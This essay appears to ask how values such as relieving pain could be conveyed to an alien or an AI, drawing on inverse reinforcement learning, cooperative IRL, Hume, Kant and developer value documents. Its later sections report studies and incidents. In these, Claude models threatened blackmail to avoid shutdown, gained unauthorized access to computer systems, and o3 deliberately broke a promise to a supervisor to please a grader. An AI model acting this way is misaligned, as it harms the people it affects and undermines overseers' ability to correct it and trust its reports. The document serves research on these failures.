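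Applying charity to values is riskier than applying it to beliefs. An alien that had never felt pain might see a patient refuse a painful operation that would save her life. If it assumed that she wanted what it would want, it would conclude that she had misunderstood the medical facts.

In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) apply radical translation to extraterrestrials. They argue that a stranger can learn an unknown language only by interacting with its speakers in a shared context and connecting what they say with what they do. Interstellar messages arrive without this context, and replies take too long, so exchanging signals alone cannot produce meaningful communication. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis consider this dangerous because two civilizations that cannot reassure each other might each attack out of fear.

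Their argument seems too strong for mathematics and physics. Reddick read Busch's message without ever interacting with him, and Juba and Sudan's weak computer gets its answer through signals alone. The argument is more convincing for pain, because the visitor learned the difference between pain and injury by questioning patients it could examine.

### What people want and how well they choose

AI researchers who try to learn values from conduct also face two unknowns, because what Tom does depends on both what he wants and how well he chooses. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring the reward function a person is trying to maximize from a record of their behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward function to behavior.

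The simplest methods assume that the person always makes the best choice. A more realistic assumption is that better actions are more likely, according to the formula

P(a) is proportional to e^(βR(a))

where R(a) is the reward for action a and β measures how reliably the person chooses. Suppose that when Tom has a headache, he takes an aspirin nine times out of ten and does nothing the tenth time. Then e^(βD) = 9, where D is how much more he values taking the aspirin, and so βD is about 2.2. If β is 1, D is 2.2. If Tom is careless and β is only 0.1, then D is 22, and he cares ten times as much. If β is −1, D is −2.2, which means that he would rather have the headache and usually chooses wrongly.

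Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming a value for β, or at least assuming that it is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without such an assumption. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) explains the person's behavior if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy. The observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching longer will not help.

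Their first result is that every reward function fits every policy. The proof takes one line: for any R, let p be the planner that ignores R and always produces π. So nothing Tom does can rule out any account of what he wants. The consequences could be severe. Whatever a machine does on his behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function it has not excluded.

The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann tested that too. To see how it fails, suppose Tom takes an aspirin for his headaches, except that in the dark he picks up the wrong bottle and takes a vitamin pill. All of these explanations predict exactly the same behavior:

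| Explanation | What Tom wants | How he chooses | How a machine would help him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible | less pain | well, except in the dark | turn on the light |
| Perfect maximizer | to do exactly what he does | perfectly | let him take the vitamin pill |
| Perfect minimizer | to do anything except what he does | as badly as possible | take away the aspirin |
| Indifferent | nothing | by a fixed rule that ignores his wants | do anything at all |
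| Sensible, reversed | more pain | by reasoning backwards | give him a headache |

The maximizer's reward function gives 1 to whatever Tom does in a situation and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest reward. The minimizer's reward function gives -1 to whatever Tom does and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the action with the lowest reward. The indifferent Tom has a reward of 0 for everything.

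Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and show that the maximizer, the minimizer and the indifferent agent are all nearly as simple as any explanation can be:

1. Take the shortest explanation there is. Applying its planner to its reward function gives Tom's policy π, and a program needs only a few more bits to do this.
2. A few more bits turn π into any of the three odd explanations. For the maximizer, they say "give 1 for what π does and 0 otherwise, then choose the highest".
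3. So each of the three is at most a small constant c longer than the shortest explanation.

The reversed explanation differs from the sensible one only by two minus signs, so it is about as simple. If −p is a planner that treats every reward function R as p would treat −R, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the three odd ones, because it has to specify which of Tom's actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people really wanted would need to include the size of the error in each case. People in different cultures also disagree about what counts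 as an error, and individuals even change their minds about it.

We could choose a programming language that makes the sensible explanation the shortest, but only if we already knew which explanation was sensible. Penalizing slow programs does not remove the problem either.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) deals with another unknown, the agent's world model. Tom might take the vitamin pill because he wants a vitamin or because he believes the pill is aspirin. Observers who cannot tell which may predict him perfectly in familiar situations and still be wrong about what he will do in a new one.

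### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People often guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasoning well. These assumptions play the same role for wants that Davidson's charity plays for beliefs. They cannot come from observation alone, because every observation also fits the perfect minimizer.

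An alien might reach some of these assumptions on its own. If it knew about natural selection, it could reason that a species that consistently chose whatever harmed it would have died out, which would count heavily against the perfect minimizer. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human goals differ from what natural selection favors, and an alien that explained all human conduct by reproduction would be puzzled by a dying man's request for morphine.

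Listening to people does not get around the theorem either, because speaking is also a kind of behavior. If Tom says that he hates headaches, the reversed explanation is that he loves them and that his words, like the pills he takes, work against what he wants. The receiver can take him at his word only by assuming, very reasonably, that people mostly mean what they say.

Looking inside the person might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. He is unlikely to beat her hand but is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and think his confidence means he has the better hand. An observer who could read her decision procedure might find that it estimates the odds from the cards and calls if she will probably win, or that it estimates them from Bob's manner and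 calls if she will probably lose. But the observer would need to know which part of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner, and that is the symbol grounding problem again.

An observer can learn a great deal more if it assumes something about how people choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as a patient who tries two painkillers and gradually settles on one. If the observer assumes only that her average loss from wrong choices shrinks to zero, it can learn which drug she prefers, but not how much better it is for her. The paper proves that no method can do more under that assumption. A machine deciding which of two patients should get a scarce drug would need to know how much better the drug is for each of them.

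If the observer also knows β and knows that her choices come to follow the formula with that β, the observer can learn from her remaining mistakes. A patient who still takes the worse drug one time in ten prefers the better one more strongly than does a patient who takes the worse drug four times in ten. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that in this case an observer can recover the sizes of the rewards, up to a constant added to all of them, by tracking how often the person takes each action.

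### People who teach on purpose

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the person as a teacher. It also corrects a flaw in the idea that a robot should copy human wants. A robot that sees people reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee rather than to want it for itself.

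"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a number, θ (theta), that only the human knows. Both players therefore gain when the human shows the robot what she wants and the robot learns it.

In their example, the human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her, and each staple 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items. The robot watches her, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00 on her own turn, but a robot that expects her to choose the best items concludes that she values both equally. It then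 makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Doing a task in the best way is therefore not always the best way to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 500 random reward functions, in which a simulated person steered a robot around a grid. If she went straight to the best spot and stayed there, the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The robot did better on its own after demonstrations that also included other good areas. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar advantage in a cooking task, in which the human chose her actions partly to show the robot which recipe she wanted.

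The method makes demanding assumptions. The human must know what she wants, and she and the robot must start with the same set of possible values for θ and agree on how likely each one is. The robot can learn from an action only if it knows what she would have done had she wanted something else, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes as a distinctive feature of these games. The human in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) can make random errors, but she and the robot must know in advance how her preferences and errors are distributed.

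A sender cannot count on an alien sharing any of this knowledge. In particular, a demonstration can single out "relieve pain" only if the receiver already considers it a possible value. If the receiver considers only "repair injuries" and "stop the noise", it will settle on whichever fits Mira's demonstrations better, however well she teaches.

Newer work relaxes some of the other assumptions. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human's preference can change from one round to the next, and the assistant sees only what she does. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) assume that people can attend to only so much at once, and so teach a robot some aspects of a task better than others. Their robot asks people to choose between options that differ in the aspects it is still uncertain about, and explains what to pay attention to. In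 simulations with few questions, this way of choosing questions improved results by up to 30.8 percent over a standard method. In a study with human users, the targeted questions and the explanations each helped the robot recover the right reward function, and they worked better together.

A sender would want to have this kind of conversation with an alien about pain. But the robot could explain things in terms its users understood, and it started with a set of aspects to ask about. Its designers had also built it to serve its users. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise define their robot's reward as the human's, whereas an alien would already have its own goals.

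## From understanding a value to acting on it

An alien with goals of its own could work out exactly what "relieve pain" means and still leave everyone in pain. Philosophers disagree about whether this would involve a mistake in reasoning. If it would, a sender might persuade the alien with a good enough argument.

### Hume and Kant on what moves a mind

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason can discover what is true and how to get what we want, but reason alone does not make us want anything. He thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. On his view, learning that Ada is in pain moves Tom to help only if he already cares about her, or about something else that helping her would achieve.

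Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, published in 2012, is a related claim about AI. He argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to reach goals. A machine could be better at these than any person and have no final goal except making paperclips. The thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if a fully rational being would have to care about morality, someone might build a machine that plans very well without being fully rational in that sense. But the thesis is only about which minds are possible, not about how likely indifference to pain is in a species that evolved in groups or a machine that learned from human writing.

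Immanuel Kant thought that moral requirements apply to every rational being, human or not. In his *Groundwork* (1785), he imagines a man who needs money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man could not borrow by making one. The man is relying on a rule he could not want everyone to follow. Kant held that a rational being can see this, and that seeing it gives the being a motive to keep its word, whatever else it wants. People still break promises because they have other motives too.

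In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel gave an argument in Kant's spirit that bears more directly on pain. Roughly, someone in pain thinks there is a reason for it to stop. If the reason is how the pain feels, and not whose it is, then there is the same reason for anyone's pain to stop. An egoist would answer that the reason is that the pain is his. Nagel thought the egoist failed to see himself as one person among others who are equally real. A receiver that had never felt pain would have no such reason of its own to extend to others, so the argument would not work on it.

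A torturer who understands pain very well and still inflicts it is an obvious problem for rationalists. They can reply that he has a motive to stop but other motives outweigh it, or that he hasn't fully grasped why pain gives him a reason to stop. If the second reply is right, a sender could not confirm that a receiver had understood until the receiver helped.

### A proof that Tom ought to help

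A sender who agreed with Kant might transmit a proof, in a language like Lean, that Tom ought to help Ada. The receiver's computer could check every step, but the proof has to start somewhere. Hume complained that writers on morality pass from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. In the standard logic of obligation, a short argument shows why they can't do this from facts alone:

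1. Suppose the symbol O, for "it ought to be the case that", appears in none of the premises, and the proof ends with O(Tom helps Ada).
2. Every rule of this logic still holds if O means "it is true that".
3. The premises don't contain O, so they mean the same on this reading. They must therefore also imply that Tom helps Ada.

Facts alone can prove that Tom ought to help only if they imply that he helps. Any useful proof therefore needs a premise about what ought to be, and a receiver that rejects this premise can agree that the proof is valid without acting on its conclusion.

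Alan Gewirth looked for a starting point that nobody who acts could reject. His argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) runs roughly like this:

1. I act for purposes that I consider good.
2. I can't pursue any purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must consider them necessary.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them.
4. My only ground for this claim is that I act for purposes, so I must grant the same right to everyone who does.

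In 2018 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded a version of this argument in the proof assistant Isabelle, so a sender could transmit something like it. Many critics object to the third step. A receiver could need freedom and fight for it without thinking that anyone owed it freedom. A formal version has to derive the third step from some axiom, and the receiver can reject that axiom.

Even a receiver that accepted every axiom might not act on them. In an 1895 story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows. Achilles asks it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. The tortoise agrees but still won't draw the conclusion, and they could go on adding premises forever. At some point a reasoner has to follow a rule, and accepting another sentence can't replace that. Motivation seems to work the same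 way, since "do what you ought to do" is another sentence the receiver could accept without acting on it.

A rationalist can answer that a receiver able to read the message already follows rules of reasoning, and that acting on reasons is part of the same ability. That may be true of some minds. But proof-checking software follows rules of inference and has no tendency to act on the results it checks, so it is possible to follow rules of reasoning without acting on reasons.

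In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky treats "fair" as the name of a particular logical entity, which axioms could define and which stays the same whatever word people use for it. If he is right, an alien could study fairness as it studies prime numbers and answer every question about it correctly, yet not act fairly. For example, it could agree that an equal division of food is fair and still eat all of it.

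On a Humean view, the sender's best hope is to connect the value with something the receiver already wants. The sender might offer new physics in exchange for help relieving pain. The receiver would then help for as long as it expected to get physics in return.

### The genie that understands

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary machine called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever outcome its user specifies without understanding what the user wants. It has a button for users to press if they regret a wish, and it avoids any future in which someone presses the button. In one case it does this by dropping a burning beam on the user, who was reaching for the button.

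A more intelligent machine might know what its makers value, and Richard Loosemore argued that this would make it safe. He thought a machine that couldn't tell human pleasure from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused about the world to become powerful. Rob Bensinger answered in 2013 that "the genie knows, but doesn't care". A very intelligent machine would understand its makers' values, perhaps better than they do, but it would act on the goal they had programmed. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* adds that such a machine would listen to people's protests and realize that its programmers now considered the goal a mistake. It still wouldn't change its behavior, because they had not programmed it to want what they want.

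Bensinger argued that programming the machine to do what people mean is a harder fix than it seems, because the programmers have to write that instruction into the first version of the machine, which is too simple to understand it. They therefore have to define "what people mean" themselves. By the time a later version could correct their definition, it would be pursuing whatever they had written. He also thought intelligence was easier to improve than ethics, because events quickly reveal a bad prediction but don't reveal a wrong answer to a moral dilemma in the same way.

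Loosemore considered it incoherent for a machine to pursue a goal that it knew to be a mistake. This is not convincing, because people do something similar. They know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it led to children, yet they use contraception without contradicting themselves.

A better reply is that Bensinger's argument assumes a goal written by hand. Language models learn from text how people use the word "pain" before their developers train them to behave in any particular way. The developers can then state a value in an ordinary sentence and rely on what the model has already learned. This largely removes the timing problem. It doesn't guarantee that the model will act on the sentence, but the model's indifference is no longer a given, and researchers can test for it.

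### Value documents and how developers use them

The largest developers now describe in natural language how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution describes the character Claude should have and gives reasons for it. OpenAI's Model Spec includes an order of priority for instructions, which places the company's own rules above users' requests. Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around a rule to complete it.

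Anthropic and OpenAI use their documents in training. Microsoft was not yet doing so when it published its draft in September 2026, according to THE Journal, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. All three documents depend on a reader that already knows what words like "harm" and "honest" mean.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies how to get from such a document to good behavior. Its main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to expose him. In one transcript, the model admits that this "could be considered blackmail" and then argues that the stakes are high. The model applied the concept correctly, so the threat did not come from misunderstanding the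 word.

The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of conversations and measured how often each copy did something seriously wrong, on average, in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They measured the training material in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Training material | Tokens | Misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | none | 22% |
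| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked with far less material, even though it did not resemble the tests. Claude had drafted each answer and then rewritten it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 percent.

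The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it, so they tested its knowledge and its conduct separately. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than the words. But later reinforcement learning improved recall without improving answers to open-ended questions about values. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted in the more advanced Claude Opus 4.5.

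Training on reasons changed the models' conduct more than training on examples did, but this does not clearly support Kant. The training adjusted the models' internal numbers until they were more likely to produce text giving such reasons, which is different from reading an argument and finding it convincing. A Humean could say that this process installed a new motive. To test whether the quality of the reasons matters, one could train another copy on equally articulate reasons for blackmail and see whether it resisted.

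### How far the training carries over

Lindsey (2026) is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written at Anthropic seven months after the study of the constitution, he reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already seen this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained the model on dilemmas like those in the tests, it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

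Models have also misbehaved outside fiction. In three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. They were running without cybersecurity safeguards for a test, and a configuration error had given them internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blames Anthropic's security practices, along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is hard to classify as a failure to understand a value or a failure to adopt it. A model that persuades itself that an action is allowed has misjudged the action, but it did so because of what it was trying to achieve.

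### Promises kept for the grader

Good behavior in a test may not show that a model has adopted a value. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Nobody can tell the two apart by watching the model while the grader rewards the intended behavior.

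Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained both copies on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were the other way around. Each copy then received a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. They counted how often the copies broke the promise:

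| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could clearly understand and keep the promise, because it usually did so when it believed that honesty would score well. In one transcript, it recalls that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task gets done, then calls its own plan "explicit deception" and carries it out. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript as a striking example, but the rates in the table don't depend on it. The late version behaves like an alien that relieves pain only as long as it expects to receive physics in return.

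The same trend appeared with preferences unrelated to ethics, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over the training run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or leadership. The results changed much less when the documents set users against leadership, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

All the o3 results come from one training run, and mostly from short tasks. Training on invented documents could also have had side effects. But the early and late versions were trained on the same documents, so a bias in the documents would not explain why the gap grew. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, also became much more responsive to the grader after training that rewarded it for cheating on programming tests. On one set of short problems, the grader's supposed preference shifted the model's choice of coding style by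 an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33 before the training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) uses a mathematical framework to explain why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Kutasov and colleagues found that variety in safety training helped good behavior carry over to new situations. Both could be true, since pleasing the grader and being honest are both general strategies. If the grader always rewards honesty, the two strategies earn the same reward, so training has no basis for favoring either one.

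### Whether a more exact statement would have helped

None of these studies tested values written in logic, but the promise in the o3 experiment was already almost formal. In temporal logic, it is

□¬Edit

which means that the model never uses the editing tool from now on. A simple program could check it. The late version of o3 knew that it was breaking the rule, so writing the rule as a formula would not have told it anything new. In the blackmail test, a precise definition of blackmail might have helped with borderline cases, such as a hint that Kyle could take as a threat. It would have made little difference to a model that had already used the word for what it was about to do.

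A formula might work less well than ordinary prose as training material. In Anthropic's experiments, the most helpful material showed an AI explaining why one action was better than another, and □¬Edit includes no such explanation. The sender could add a formal derivation of it from more general values, but nobody has compared training on such derivations with training on ordinary explanations.

Exactness helps with enforcement because software could apply the formula to block any attempt by the model to use the tool. The promise would then hold regardless of the model's goals. Developers can do this because they control the computer the model runs on, whereas an interstellar sender controls nothing at the receiver's end.
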